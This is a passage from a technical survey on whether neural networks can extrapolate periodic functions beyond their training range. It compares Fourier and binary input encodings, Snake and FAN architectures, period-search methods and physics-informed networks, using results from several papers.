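The encoded network had an easy task because its first input, sin x, was already the answer. The test interval made the task even easier because it is exactly one period long. Its codes go once around the circle, as the training codes do, so the errors inside and outside the training range agree. For this target, the experiment only confirms what had already been proved.

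The raw-input result is more informative because the network's training error did not predict it. Inside the training range, that network fitted the sine as closely as the encoded one, but outside the range it did about 500 times worse.

The experiment does not show that the sine was the right continuation, because the degree-9 Taylor polynomial fits the training range almost as well. The encoded network's predictions are off by 99.8% when scored against that polynomial, about the same as always predicting zero.

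Aguilar and colleagues also tried the opposite pairing with SINDy, which fits a polynomial in the given inputs and drops terms with small coefficients. They gave it sin x and cos x as inputs and trained it on values of the Taylor polynomial. Its squared error, divided by the target's mean square, was about 0.000003 inside the training range and 0.998 outside. When they gave it powers of x and trained it on values of the sine, the error outside was about 37,000. For both functions, the error outside was practically zero when the inputs matched the function that had produced the data.

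### Targets that need more than a copy

In a harder test, the target was sin x cos 2x and the inputs were sin x, cos x, sin 2x and cos 2x. The training range was again −π to π, and the test range was 2π to 4π. The target can be rewritten as

$$\sin x\cos 2x = \tfrac12\sin 3x - \tfrac12\sin x .$$

No weighted sum of the four inputs equals the target's sin 3x term, so linear regression had an error of about 82%. The best weighted sum is −½ sin x, which leaves out the sin 3x term entirely, and that term's average size is 82% of the target's. An MLP on the same inputs had an error of only 2.5% because it can combine them nonlinearly. For instance, sin 3x can be computed from sin x as 3 sin x − 4 sin³x.

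Linear regression would have failed equally inside the training range, because the same codes occur there. Its failure can therefore be detected without testing outside that range, whereas the raw-input MLP's failure on the sine cannot.

When a target has a trend, a low error inside the training range doesn't reveal that the model will fail outside it. Aguilar and colleagues used SINDy to fit the slopes of x² and x³ + x with polynomials in sin x and cos x up to degree 2. Inside the training range, the squared error was zero to four decimal places. Outside, it was 0.85 for x² and 0.56 for x³ + x, on a scale where a model with no terms scores 1. The predictions were wrong because the encoding kept them bounded, while the slopes of both targets grow without limit.

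An encoding can also suit the target function without helping an MLP extrapolate. Taking logarithms of both x and y turns y = x² into the straight line log y = 2 log x. Aguilar and colleagues trained models on noisy values of x² for x between 1 and 2 and tested them for x between 2 and 10. With logarithms, linear regression had an error of 3.2%, while an MLP had 83.3%, hardly better than its 85.1% on the raw input. The logarithm of x runs from 0 to 0.69 in the training range and from 0.69 to 2.30 in the test range, so the MLP still had to extrapolate. A Fourier encoding with the right period avoids this problem because the codes from the training range repeat in the test range.

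Extrapolation with Fourier encodings depends on the training examples covering a full cycle. *From Tables to Time* (2025) tested a pretrained model on predicting sin(nt) from sin t and cos t, with examples from only half a cycle. The model failed on the other half.

### Counting the cycles in the interval

In all of these tests, the experimenters chose the encoding to fit the target. Powell and colleagues at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center instead used a fixed list of frequencies not matched to any target. The first version of their paper, *Extrapolation of Periodic Functions Using Binary Encoding of Continuous Numerical Values* (December 2025), compared encodings on four signals, mostly through plots, and concluded that the Fourier encoding fails to extrapolate periodic functions. In the revised version, which scores the predictions and varies the number of cycles, the Fourier encoding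 succeeds at some cycle counts and fails at others.

The network is an MLP with five layers of 512 units. Inputs are scaled to run from 0 to 1. The network trains on inputs up to 0.7 and is tested on the rest. The targets are four periodic waveforms, including a sine, and the Fourier encoding uses the frequencies 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. An error of 0 means perfect predictions, and an error of 1 means predictions no better than always predicting the target's mean.

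With 16 frequencies, the Fourier encoding had these errors on the sine:

| Cycles between 0 and 1 | Error outside the training range |
|---|---|
| 24 | 0.004 |
| 22.63 | 0.972 |
| 17 | 0.353 |

The target's frequency cannot explain the difference, because the lowest-frequency sine of the three did not have the smallest error and the highest-frequency one had almost none.

Powell and colleagues explain the success at 24 cycles through the slowest feature, the sine and cosine with frequency 1. All the other frequencies are even, so each completes a whole number of cycles in half the interval. The codes of 0.35 and 0.85 therefore differ only in the slowest pair, which is (0.81, −0.59) at 0.35 and (−0.81, 0.59) at 0.85. If the network ignores that pair, its output at 0.85 equals its output at 0.35, and its predictions from 0.7 to 1 copy its fit from 0.2 to 0.5.

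The copy is correct only if C, the number of cycles in the whole interval, is even, because half the interval then contains a whole number of cycles. With 24 cycles, the copy is shifted by 12 cycles and matches the target. With 17, it is shifted by 8.5 cycles, so it has a peak wherever the target has a trough. With 22.63, it is shifted by about 11.31 cycles and is 113 degrees out of phase.

At 24 cycles the network could also fit the target without the frequencies 2 and 4. The remaining frequencies are all multiples of 8, so their codes repeat every eighth of the interval, and the target completes exactly three cycles in each eighth. The training range contains five of these eighths and part of another. The proofs about whole multiples of one frequency cover this case, in which a network is as accurate outside the training range as inside it.

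The explanation is less complete for the other two counts, 17 and 22.63 cycles. A pure copy would do worse than predicting the mean at both. At 17 cycles each error would be twice the size of the true answer, and at 22.63 the typical error would be 1.7 times the typical size of the target. The measured scores are below 1, so these networks weren't purely copying.

A likely explanation is that the network has to use the slowest pair to fit the training data. At 17 cycles, the correct outputs at 0.1 and 0.6 are opposite, and both inputs lie in the training range. Without the slowest pair, the network would have to give them the same output. But from 0.7 to 1, the slowest pair takes values that never occurred in training, so the training data do not determine the network's output there. The error of 0.353 means that this output was partly right.

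The same arithmetic accounts for the results in the first version, where the signals did not fit a whole number of cycles into the interval:

| Signal | Cycles in half the interval | Phase error of a copy | Fourier encoding outside the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| sin x, for x up to 100 | 7.96 | 15° | good at first, then drifted |
| sin x + 2.5 sin(1.4x + 3.7), for x up to 400 | 31.83 and 44.56 | 61° and 157° | failed |
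| Sawtooth of period 3.1 plus triangle wave of period 5, for x up to 200 | 32.26 and 20 | 93° and 0° | vague resemblance |

The first signal has almost 16 cycles in the interval, so a copy is nearly right. If x had gone up to 150, the signal would have had about 24 cycles, and the copy would have been about 23 degrees out of phase.

The first version also gave the Fourier encoding 48 frequencies, up to 2⁴⁷. Neighbouring training inputs were about 0.0001 apart, so 34 of those frequencies completed more than a full cycle from one input to the next. Their values at the training inputs were effectively random numbers, which make it easy for the network to overfit.

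In both versions, the raw-input baseline never fitted the training data, because spectral bias kept it from following so many cycles. Its errors outside the range therefore show little about extrapolation. The sine experiment by Aguilar and colleagues is a fairer comparison because it covered a single cycle, which the raw-input network fitted well.

### Binary digits in place of sines

Powell and colleagues mainly propose a different encoding, which writes the scaled input in binary and gives the network each digit as a separate input. For example, 0.35 is 0.01011001… in binary, so the first four inputs are 0, 1, 0 and 1. As the scaled input increases, each digit switches between 0 and 1 at regular intervals, like a square wave. Its frequency matches one in the Fourier encoding, with frequency 1 for the first digit, 2 for the second and 4 for the third.

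At 22.63 cycles, the binary encoding extrapolated better than the Fourier encoding, which did hardly better than predicting the mean. This is the most interesting result in the paper because the network had no input at the target's frequency, and repeating its earlier output would have been wrong.

The paper argues that a binary code does not change character outside the training range. Once the training inputs pass 0.5, every digit has been both 0 and 1, but not every combination of digits has appeared. If training stops at 0.7, the first two digits can be 00, 01 or 10, while every input from 0.75 to 1 begins with 11.

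To predict a sine correctly there, the network has to add the phase shifts produced by each digit. For a sine with C cycles, changing the first digit from 0 to 1 moves the phase forward by C/2 cycles and changing the second moves it by C/4, so changing both must move it by 3C/4. The network can infer the separate shifts from training data, but no example requires it to add them.

The first version's experiments on the training limit fit this account. Powell and colleagues moved the edge of the training range from 0.1 to 0.7 while keeping the number of examples and training cycles fixed. With an edge of 0.3, 0.4 or 0.5, the first digit was always 0 in training, and the network's output restarted at 0.5 as if from 0, producing the half-interval copy again. With an edge of 0.6, the first digit took both values in training, but the prediction still failed at 0.75, where the combination 11 first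 appears. The sine continued properly only with an edge of 0.7.

The encoding also failed when the training data covered only one or two complete cycles of a sine, and the network's predictions did not resemble a sine at all. They improved between three and five cycles and were nearly perfect by seven. Small or noisy datasets affected the network less. With only 250 data points, the continuation still looked like a sine. The network also recovered the curve with noise up to twice the sine's amplitude, though less accurately as the noise grew.

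A binary encoding also limits how far ahead a network can predict. The code stops at 1, and the training range has to extend past 0.5, so the prediction range is always shorter than the training range. Powell and colleagues recommend training up to at least 0.7, which allows predictions for at most another 43% of the training length. A Fourier encoding with the correct period has no such limit.

Why the binary encoding works is still unknown, and the paper leaves the theory to future work. It does examine the internal signals of the network trained on sin x. Reducing each layer's 512 values to three dimensions showed that the inputs clustered by their phase within the cycle, and that each cluster had its own combination of the fifth, sixth and seventh digits. The paper concludes that the network uses the digits to represent phase instead of position.

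This evidence is weaker than it looks. The sine had 15.92 cycles in the interval, so one cycle lasted almost exactly a sixteenth of it. The first four digits of a binary number determine which sixteenth it lies in, and the next three determine roughly where it lies within that sixteenth. For this sine, the fifth to seventh digits therefore give the approximate phase, which drifts by only 30 degrees over the whole interval because 15.92 is not exactly 16. Given this choice of signal, one would expect a cluster for each combination of those digits.

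The results were less clear for the sum of two sines. The clusters changed from layer to layer, and after the second layer the method for separating them was no longer considered reliable. The revised version's result at 22.63 cycles is harder to explain by alignment, because one cycle of that sine does not match any binary fraction.

### Several periodic inputs at once

Unlike the sine, many practical targets depend on several inputs, such as the hour, the day of the year and the angle of a machine part. Aguilar and colleagues built a controlled benchmark for this case with d inputs, each with period 2π. They trained on inputs between 0 and 2π and tested after adding 2π to every input, which leaves the encoding unchanged if each input x_j is encoded as (sin x_j, cos x_j). They used the tanh MLP from the sine experiment. They ran each setting with 100 random seeds, except in the test that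 encodes only some of the inputs.

They conclude from this benchmark that extrapolation has three conditions. The encoding must suit the target, the model must be able to express the target as a function of the code, and the examples must cover the space of codes, which takes about 4^d examples.

They tested the encoding with 4,096 examples of the target

$$g(x) = 0.65\cdot\frac1d\sum_{j=1}^{d}\sin x_j \;+\; 0.35\prod_{j=1}^{d}\sin x_j .$$

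The table gives the root-mean-square error outside the training range. For comparison, it also gives the errors of always predicting the mean and of a model that gets the sum right but leaves out the product. Both comparison errors follow from the formula.

| Inputs d | Raw input | Fourier encoding | Predicting the mean | Leaving out the product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.560 | 0.003 | 0.369 | 0.175 |
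| 4 | 0.360 | 0.009 | 0.246 | 0.088 |
| 6 | 0.247 | 0.019 | 0.193 | 0.044 |
| 8 | 0.289 | 0.028 | 0.164 | 0.022 |
| 12 | 0.428 | 0.008 | 0.133 | 0.005 |

With raw inputs, the network did worse than the mean in every row, and the Fourier encoding reduced its error by a factor of 10 to 190.

With 8 and 12 inputs, the encoded network showed no sign of learning the product of sines. Its error was slightly larger than the error of leaving the product out, shown in the last column. A product of 12 sines is almost always close to zero, so ignoring it adds little error. The network learned a sum of separate sines, which takes far fewer examples. The 12-input result is therefore consistent with the sample requirement, even though the network had 4,096 examples and 4¹² is about 17 million.

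Aguilar and colleagues tested how much the interactions matter by using targets that sum the products of every possible set of q inputs. With four inputs and 4⁴ = 256 examples, R² was 0.992 when q was 2 and 0.988 when q was 3, but only 0.666 when all four inputs were multiplied together. With six and eight inputs, R² also dropped only when q equalled d, the number of inputs.

They take the drop as evidence for the condition that the model must be able to express the interaction. But with 5⁴ = 625 examples, the same network reached 0.988 on the product of all four inputs, so it could express the function and had previously had too few examples. The test on sin x cos 2x is better evidence for the condition, because no amount of data would have helped linear regression there.

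The sample requirement comes from the hardest case, where the target is the product of all the inputs. The table shows R² outside the training range, with the number of examples in brackets.

| Inputs d | 3^d examples | 4^d examples | 5^d examples | 6^d examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | −0.78 (81) | 0.66 (256) | 0.988 (625) | 0.997 (1,296) |
| 6 | −0.79 (729) | 0.70 (4,096) | 0.991 (15,625) | 0.996 (46,656) |
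| 8 | −0.67 (6,561) | 0.86 (65,536) | not run | not run |

With d inputs, the network needed roughly 4^d training examples to do better than predicting the mean, and about 5^d to predict accurately. For eight inputs, 5^d would be 390,625 examples. These estimates apply to this network on this kind of target, and they are too high for targets whose inputs interact only a few at a time.

In all these tests, R² was nearly the same inside and outside the training range. With four inputs and 256 examples, for instance, it was 0.660 inside and 0.661 outside. The design guarantees this, because adding 2π to an input does not change its encoding. The number of examples needed is therefore the number needed to interpolate. A network with the right encoding but too few examples fails inside the training range as well as outside it, so an ordinary test on held-out data from that range would reveal the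 failure.

The benchmark also shows how noise in the training answers affects an encoded network. With four inputs and 4,096 examples of the sum-and-product target, noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 lowered R² from 0.999 to 0.908. With eight inputs, it lowered R² from 0.970 to 0.462. At a noise level of 0.3, which is larger than the spread of the target itself, R² was negative for every number of inputs tested, meaning that always predicting the mean would have been better. The encoded network still had a smaller error than the raw-input one at every noise level, and Aguilar and colleagues conclude that noise does not remove the right encoding's advantage over raw inputs. The encoding puts the test codes among the training codes, but it does not stop a large network from fitting the noise in the training answers.

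### Encoding only some of the inputs

Real data often mix periodic and non-periodic inputs, or include periodic inputs that nobody has recognised as periodic. Aguilar and colleagues imitated this by encoding only some of the four inputs and leaving the rest as raw numbers. They ran each version with three random seeds.

| Inputs encoded | Error inside the range | Error outside the range |
|---|---|---|
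| 0 of 4 | 0.019 | 0.353 |
| 1 of 4 | 0.016 | 0.503 |
| 2 of 4 | 0.013 | 0.599 |
| 3 of 4 | 0.019 | 0.535 |
| 4 of 4 | 0.009 | 0.009 |

Encoding one, two or three of the inputs made the extrapolation error larger than encoding none. The errors inside the training range were all small, so checking them would not have revealed this.

Aguilar and colleagues attribute this to the product term, which ties all four inputs together. That can only be part of the reason, because the term accounts for about an eighth of the target's variance. A network that predicted the sines of the three encoded inputs correctly and ignored both the fourth input and the product would have an error of 0.14, but the actual error was 0.535. So the raw input must also have worsened the predictions for the encoded ones. A likely cause is that each hidden unit adds up all its inputs before applying the activation. A raw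 input of 10, when training stopped at 6.3, can push a tanh unit onto its flat part, where it barely responds to the other inputs. They did not test this explanation, but one way to do so would be to use a network that processes each input separately before combining them.

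## Experiments in which the right frequency is not known

Aguilar and colleagues knew that every input in their benchmark had period 2π, but with most real data the period is not known in advance. Training the frequency by gradient descent along with the other weights usually works only if its starting value is already close to the right one.

### The loss as a function of frequency

Suppose the target is sin(w₀x), the model is sin(wx), and w is the only weight. Both frequencies are in radians per unit of x, which is 2π times the number of cycles. If the training inputs fill the interval from 0 to T and d = w − w₀, the average squared error is

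$$L(w) \approx 1 - \frac{\sin(dT)}{dT}.$$

The 1 comes from the squares of the two sines, which average one half each, and the fraction comes from the product of the two sines. The formula leaves out terms that become small once the range covers several cycles.

The loss is 0 at the right frequency, w₀, and rises to 1.22 when w is off by 4.49/T. Beyond that, it oscillates around 1 with shrinking amplitude. Gradient descent moves w in the direction that lowers the loss, so it reaches w₀ only if it starts within about 4.5/T of it. From farther away, it usually stops at one of the other local minima. The nearest is 7.73/T from w₀ and has a loss of 0.87, only slightly better than the loss of 1 for a sine of an unrelated frequency.

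With w₀ = 1 and T = 10π, the training range holds five cycles and the margin is 0.14. Training that starts at 1.1 finds the right frequency, while training that starts at 1.2 ends at about 1.25. If the model can also adjust its amplitude and phase, the margin widens only to 2π/T, or 0.2, the frequency error at which the model gains or loses one whole cycle over the training range.

A longer training range makes the search harder, because the margin for the starting frequency halves whenever T doubles. With five cycles the starting frequency must be within 14% of the right one, and with fifty cycles within 1.4%. Yet a longer range also determines the frequency more precisely. For 200 evenly spaced examples over 10π, with noise of 0.1, the lowest standard error an unbiased estimate can have (the Cramér–Rao bound) is 0.0011, about 130 times smaller than the margin. The examples are therefore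 enough to estimate the frequency accurately, but gradient descent cannot reach it from most starting points.

Hayes, Saitis and Fazekas (2022), in *Sinusoidal Frequency Estimation by Gradient Descent*, studied this problem for audio signals of 4,096 samples, a length at which a frequency drawn at random from the tested range has less than a one in a thousand chance of falling within the margin. When they fitted mixtures of 2, 8 or 32 ordinary sines by gradient descent, the error barely fell.

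Their remedy gives each wave a second adjustable number that makes it fade over time. Training can then fade the wave, correct its frequency and restore its strength. This probably works because a fading wave depends mainly on its first few samples, so T is effectively small and the margin is wide. On a single noisy sine, the method came close to the accuracy of estimators that do not use gradients. Many of those estimators search coarsely over frequencies and then refine the result locally.

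### What a slightly wrong frequency costs

A frequency error of d becomes a phase error of φ = dx at distance x. For a sine wave of amplitude 1, the squared error averaged over a cycle is 1 − cos φ, compared with one half for always predicting zero. The prediction is worse than always predicting zero once φ passes 60 degrees, a sixth of a cycle. This takes about 17 cycles if the frequency is wrong by 1%, and fewer than two if it is wrong by 10%.

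Aguilar and colleagues measured the error caused by using the wrong frequency on their periodic benchmark with two inputs. They trained an MLP on inputs from 0 to 2π, encoded as (sin ωx, cos ωx), and tested it on the next period. The correct value of ω is 1. The last column of the table is calculated from the target's formula rather than measured, assuming that the network fits perfectly inside the training range and that its only error outside is a phase shift.

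| ω | Error inside the range | Error outside the range | Error from the phase shift alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.004 | 0.258 | 0.273 |
| 0.95 | 0.006 | 0.130 | 0.134 |
| 1.00 | 0.008 | 0.008 | 0 |
| 1.05 | 0.028 | 0.144 | 0.121 |
| 1.10 | 0.071 | 0.298 | 0.227 |
| Raw input | 0.012 | 0.554 | |

At ω = 0.90, moving any input forward by one period gives it the same code as a point 40 degrees too early in the cycle, so the network gives the answer for that earlier point. This shift accounts for nearly all of the error when the frequency is too low.

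Aguilar and colleagues describe the degradation as graceful. That is true in the first period outside the training range, where the error is lower than the 0.369 that always predicting the mean would give. But the shift grows with every period. By the same arithmetic, a network with ω = 0.90 should have an error of about 0.48 in the second period outside the range, which is worse than predicting the mean. A network with ω = 0.95 should become worse than predicting the mean in the third.

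A wrong frequency shows up in the training fit only when it is too high. At ω = 1.10, the training inputs go around the circle 1.1 times, so inputs near the two ends share codes but have different answers, which makes the fit worse. At ω = 0.90, they cover nine tenths of the circle, so every input has its own code and the MLP can fit almost anything. Its training error was no worse than with the right frequency, so minimizing the training loss would not push ω up towards 1.

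An MLP that receives a Fourier code and is trained on only one period of data fits well at many frequencies, so no single frequency is best. This problem differs from the ripples, which often keep gradient descent from reaching the clear best value for a single sine with an adjustable frequency.

Random noise in the encoding does affect the error inside the training range. When Aguilar and colleagues added noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to the sines and cosines, the error was 0.043 inside the range and 0.042 outside it.

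### Letting the network learn the frequency

Aguilar and colleagues also trained networks that adjust one frequency for each input. They drew the starting frequencies at random between 0.1 and 10, evenly on a logarithmic scale, and call this initialization deliberately misspecified. The table shows errors outside the training range, averaged over 100 runs.

| Inputs | Raw input | Learned frequencies | Right frequencies | Predicting the mean |
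|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.949 | 0.736 | 0.004 | 0.707 |
| 2 | 0.560 | 0.509 | 0.003 | 0.369 |
| 4 | 0.360 | 0.428 | 0.009 | 0.246 |
| 6 | 0.247 | 0.370 | 0.019 | 0.193 |
| 8 | 0.289 | 0.274 | 0.028 | 0.164 |
| 12 | 0.428 | 0.249 | 0.008 | 0.133 |

On average, learned frequencies never beat predicting the mean. With one input, the errors had a standard deviation of 0.49 across runs, so the learned frequency was probably right in some runs and far off in others. With several inputs, every frequency must be right at once, so success is less likely.

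These networks were trained on only one period of data, which is close to the hardest case. With more periods, a wrong frequency would fit the training data poorly, so the training loss would at least indicate the right one.

### Snake, an activation with a periodic part

Ziyin and colleagues put the periodicity into the activation instead of the input. Their activation, which they call Snake, is

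$$\mathrm{Snake}_a(x) = x + \frac{1}{a}\sin^2(ax).$$

Earlier researchers had found plain sine activations hard to train. Ziyin and colleagues attribute this to the sine's rising and falling. Adding 2π to a unit's weighted sum leaves its output unchanged, which creates infinitely many local minima. Snake never decreases, because its slope, 1 + sin(2ax), is never negative. They prefer Snake to x + sin x because it curves more near zero, where most weighted sums start, and they conjecture that this helps it fit.

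They also proved what they call a universal extrapolation theorem. For any continuous periodic target with a piecewise continuous slope, a Snake network with one hidden layer can approximate the target as closely as desired at every real x. No ReLU or tanh network can do this, because far from the data its output approaches a straight line or a constant.

The proof builds the target's Fourier series from pairs of Snake units. Adding two units with input weights 1 and −1 cancels their linear parts and leaves a constant minus a cosine. Each pair supplies one cosine and each frequency needs two pairs, so a series with m frequencies takes 4m units.

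The theorem shows that suitable weights exist, but it doesn't show that training finds them. Training would have to put the units' frequencies at exact multiples of the target's and make the straight-line parts cancel exactly, because any leftover slope makes the error grow with distance. The loss also still has ripples with a rising activation, because the periodic part of a unit with input weight w has frequency 2aw, and the error depends on that frequency through the same kind of rippling average.

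A Snake network with a learnable a fitted the weekly temperatures of Minamitorishima, which ReLU and tanh networks had failed to fit, and continued the record with the right yearly period. A second experiment used 25 readings of one person's body temperature, taken over ten days. ReLU and tanh networks predicted more than 39°C twenty days after the last reading. The Snake network's predictions stayed between 35.5 and 37.5°C, and their average daily cycle was lowest at about 4 a.m., although there were no readings between midnight and 8 a.m. This matches what physiologists know about body temperature, but there was no test set, so the experiment shows only that the continuation is plausible.

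Ziyin and colleagues trained a Snake network on US share index data from 1995 to January 2020 and tested it on the next four months, where its squared error was 0.0089, against 0.0113 for a ReLU network. They then used it to forecast up to 2023, and it predicted a recession lasting until early 2022, but US share prices regained their earlier peak in August 2020 and rose through 2021. If the economy does follow a cycle of eight to ten years, as they suppose, the training data covered at most about three cycles.

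The value of a also matters. They recommend about 0.5 for ordinary tasks and between 5 and 50 for tasks expected to be periodic. When they fitted sin x + ¼ sin 4x, a network with a = 1 missed the faster wave, while one with a = 16 seemed to learn it. Choosing a therefore still requires a rough idea of the frequencies in the target.

### A benchmark that separates known from unknown periods

Belcak and Wattenhofer (2022), in *Periodic Extrapolative Generalisation in Neural Networks*, distinguish three tasks. The easiest is fitting a periodic signal without extrapolating. The next is extrapolating when the period is roughly known, and the hardest is extrapolating when the model must find the period itself.

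Their signals add and multiply elementary waves, such as sines, square waves and sawtooths. Each signal has a period between 0.5 and 1 and values between −1 and 1. The training range covers ten periods, and the test range extends five periods beyond it on each side. They repeated every run with six optimisers and found no significant differences between the optimisers. The table shows the average squared error outside the training range for signals without noise.

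| Model | Squared error |
|---|---|
| x + sin x activation | 5.095 |
| Snake, a learned | 0.391 |
| Snake, a fixed | 0.375 |
| Sine activation | 0.209 |
| Recurrent networks (three kinds) | 0.071 to 0.081 |
| Search over periods (three kinds) | 0.046 to 0.050 |

Always predicting zero would score 0.5 on a sine of full height, but many of these signals vary less than that, and the paper gives no score for a constant guess. Belcak and Wattenhofer conclude that periodic and Snake activations consistently fail at extrapolation, whether or not a is learnable. (They report noisy signals and signals with a trend too, but those two tables have identical rows for the sine and cosine activations, which suggests a copying error.)

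They also found that training Snake often raised the frequency instead of finding the right one. Since sin²(ax)/a shrinks as a grows, a high-frequency Snake unit is almost a straight line, and the network can fit the training data with such units much as it would with ordinary ones. In a cleaner test, a single Snake unit had to learn a Snake signal with a = 1, starting from values of a between 0.7 and 1.3. Most runs settled in nearby local minima, and only a small minority reached a = 1.

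The recurrent networks received the last seven values of the signal and predicted the next one, then used their own predictions as input to predict further ahead. This probably helps because the inputs stay similar to those seen in training. A sine sampled at steps of Δ obeys y(x + Δ) = 2 cos(wΔ) y(x) − y(x − Δ) everywhere, so a network that learns this rule inside the training range can apply it outside. But small errors accumulate, and the most common fault was a predicted signal that ran slightly too fast or too slow. A recurrent network that received x itself failed to extrapolate.

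### Searching over candidate periods

The best method in the benchmark, by Belcak and Wattenhofer, trains a population of small networks, each with its own fixed guess p for the period. It does not learn p by gradient descent. One part of each network receives x mod p, the position within the current cycle, so its input stays bounded and repeats with period p. A second part is linear and can follow a trend. After training, the method takes the networks with the lowest validation loss and picks new guesses between their values of p and those of their neighbours. The search lasts ten generations. A variant uses Bayesian optimisation to choose the guesses.

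The search began with eight guesses spread evenly from 0.5 to 1, the range from which Belcak and Wattenhofer drew the true periods. This gave it a considerable advantage over the other methods. Neighbouring guesses were 0.07 apart, so one of them was always within 0.036 of the true period. By the one-cycle rule, ten cycles of a wave with period 0.75 allow an error of about 0.07, so at least one guess started close enough to the signal's basic period. Belcak and Wattenhofer note that the two evolutionary versions of the search, which scored almost the same here, begin to differ once the range is wider and contains several multiples of the period.

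Validation examples from inside the training range were enough to choose a good period, even though such examples cannot be used to distinguish a sine from its Taylor polynomial. The findings are consistent because every candidate here was periodic, and a wrong period fits visibly badly over ten cycles. In the benchmark of Aguilar and colleagues, which covers one cycle, a low frequency fits as well as the right one.

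Ziyin and colleagues would accept much of this. Both papers agree that ReLU and tanh networks cannot continue a periodic signal, and that the problem is easier when the period is known. Ziyin and colleagues also leave open whether better activations than Snake exist. The papers disagree about whether training finds the period when it isn't given, and about recurrent networks. On a noisy sine with about 1.6 cycles of training data, Ziyin and colleagues found that Snake clearly beat a simple recurrent network.

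The number of cycles may explain part of the difference. Over 1.6 cycles, the starting frequency can be off by about 60% and still lie within the margin, while over ten cycles it can be off by only 10%. The island temperatures do not fit this explanation well, because they span many yearly cycles and Snake still found the period.

*Extrapolation of Periodic Functions Using Binary Encoding of Continuous Numerical Values* uses fixed encodings that supply many frequencies, all powers of two, which avoids searching for the right frequency. Whether these encodings extrapolate depends on how many cycles the signal completes.

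### Fourier Analysis Networks

A more recent design learns many frequencies at once. Dong, Li and colleagues (2024), in *FAN*, introduced the Fourier Analysis Network, in which every hidden layer has the form

$$\phi(x) = \big[\cos(W_p x),\; \sin(W_p x),\; \sigma(B + Wx)\big].$$

By default, half of a layer's outputs are sines and cosines and the other half are GELU units. Training adjusts the frequencies, which are the weights in W_p. In the tests on periodic functions, the layers were 2,048 units wide, so the first layer started with 512 frequencies. This should help with the ripples, since at least one of 512 starting frequencies is much more likely than a single one to be near the right frequency.

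Dong and colleagues trained these networks on part of a long interval, with 10,000 examples per period, and tested them on the whole of it. The targets ranged from a plain sine to

$$y = e^{\sin^2(\pi x) + \cos x + (x \bmod 3) - 1},$$

whose exponent combines terms with periods 1, 2π and 3. In their plots, the Fourier Analysis Network follows the targets outside the training range while an MLP, a transformer and a KAN (a network with learnable activations) go astray. On the harder functions, the other networks' training loss settled or fell while their test loss rose sharply. They also compared it with a Snake network and found that Snake's benefit was limited outside the training range, which supports Belcak and Wattenhofer.

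In one comparison, an MLP given a fixed encoding with the wrong frequency did no better than predicting the mean. The target was x mod 5, a sawtooth of period 5, and the MLP received sin x and cos x, which have period 2π. Its loss stayed at about 2.08, which is the variance of x mod 5 (25/12), while the Fourier Analysis Network reached 0.17. The encoding didn't help because, over many cycles, the position within a 2π cycle carries almost no information about the position within a cycle of 5.

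The evidence for extrapolation consists mostly of plots, and Dong and colleagues did not vary the number of training cycles, which would test how well the network extrapolates with a narrower margin. The design also does not guarantee that predictions stay periodic or even bounded. The GELU units in the first layer receive the raw input, so with one hidden layer the error on a periodic target can grow without limit, as it can when a ReLU network receives the raw coordinate alongside a Fourier encoding. The error may still stay small over the distances plotted.

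## Tests on physical equations and scientific data

Scientists often know an equation that a function satisfies as well as some of its values. A physics-informed neural network (PINN) uses that equation during training. The network receives a position x and a time t, and outputs an estimate ũ(x, t) of some quantity, such as temperature. Its loss is

$$L = \frac{1}{N_u}\sum_{i=1}^{N_u}\big(\tilde u(x_i,t_i)-u_i\big)^2 \;+\; \frac{1}{N_f}\sum_{j=1}^{N_f}\Big(\tilde u_t+\mathcal N(\tilde u)\Big)^2\Big|_{(x_j,t_j)} .$$

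The sum over N_u points compares the network's output with the known values at the starting time and at the edges of the region. The sum over N_f points measures the residual, which is how far the output violates the equation u_t + N(u) = 0, where u_t is the rate of change of u over time and N(u) collects the other terms. Computing the residual at any point does not require knowing the solution.

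For many equations, the initial state and boundary values determine the solution at every later time. In principle, this means a PINN can avoid the ambiguity between a sine and its Taylor polynomial. But the loss measures violations of the equation only at the training points. If they all have t ≤ 0.5, violating the equation at t = 0.6 does not increase the loss. Adding later points would fix this, but the network would have to be retrained each time somebody needs a later prediction.

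### Four equations, trained on the first half

Fesser, Qiu and D'Amico-Wong (2023), in *Understanding and Mitigating Extrapolation Failures in Physics-Informed Neural Networks*, trained PINNs to solve four equations at times from 0 to 0.5 and tested them at times up to 1. The networks had four layers of 50 tanh units. Two of the equations describe diffusion, and their solutions are fixed patterns that fade over time, such as e^(−t) sin πx. The solution of Burgers' equation, a simple model of a fluid, starts as a sine wave and steepens into a near-jump at x = 0. The Allen–Cahn equation describes a material that separates into two phases with sharp boundaries.

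All four networks fitted the training range almost perfectly. Past t = 0.5, the error grew roughly exponentially with time for every equation. For the diffusion equation with several frequencies, the prediction at t = 1 still nearly matched the true solution, but the errors for Burgers' equation and the Allen–Cahn equation became much larger. A revised version of the paper reports relative error, the size of the error divided by the size of the solution, so always predicting zero would give an error of 1. Averaged over 15 runs, the relative error was 0.038 for diffusion with several frequencies and 0.383 for Burgers' equation.

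Once a network fitted the training range well, more layers, wider layers, more training points and longer training made no difference to the extrapolation error. Replacing tanh with a sine activation did not help either. *Development and Validation of a Physics-Guided Machine Learning Extrapolation Framework* (2026) also reports that simply enlarging the network was not the solution to a PINN's failure on a diffusion problem. It traces the failure to one feature of the architecture, and a corresponding change to the architecture removed it.

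### High frequencies and shifting frequencies

Fesser and colleagues split the extrapolation error by spatial frequency and found most of it in the low frequencies, partly because those have the largest amplitudes. Spectral bias, the tendency of networks to learn slow variation first, was one suspected cause of the failures, but it should put most of the error in the high frequencies.

They then built a diffusion problem with the solution

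$$u(x,t) = e^{-t}\sum_{j=1}^{K}\frac{\sin jx}{j}$$

and varied K. The networks extrapolated well even with K = 20, although the larger values needed larger networks. High frequencies alone therefore do not cause the failure.

They attribute PINNs' failures to changes over time in the balance between frequencies, which they call a spectral shift. To measure it, they compute the amplitude of each spatial frequency at a given time and scale the amplitudes to add up to 1. The distance between two times is the sum of the absolute differences between their cumulative distributions. They add up these distances over pairs of times, one inside the training range and one outside, and give more weight to pairs that are close together.

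The total shift is zero for the diffusion problems. For 50 versions of Burgers' equation and 50 of Allen–Cahn, each with a different physical constant, larger shifts came with larger extrapolation errors. The pattern also held for two harder equations. The Beltrami flow, a three-dimensional fluid flow with no shift, had errors of 0.006 to 0.013. The nonlinear Schrödinger equation, which has a shift, had errors as high as 0.94 for the real part of the solution and 4.27 for the imaginary part.

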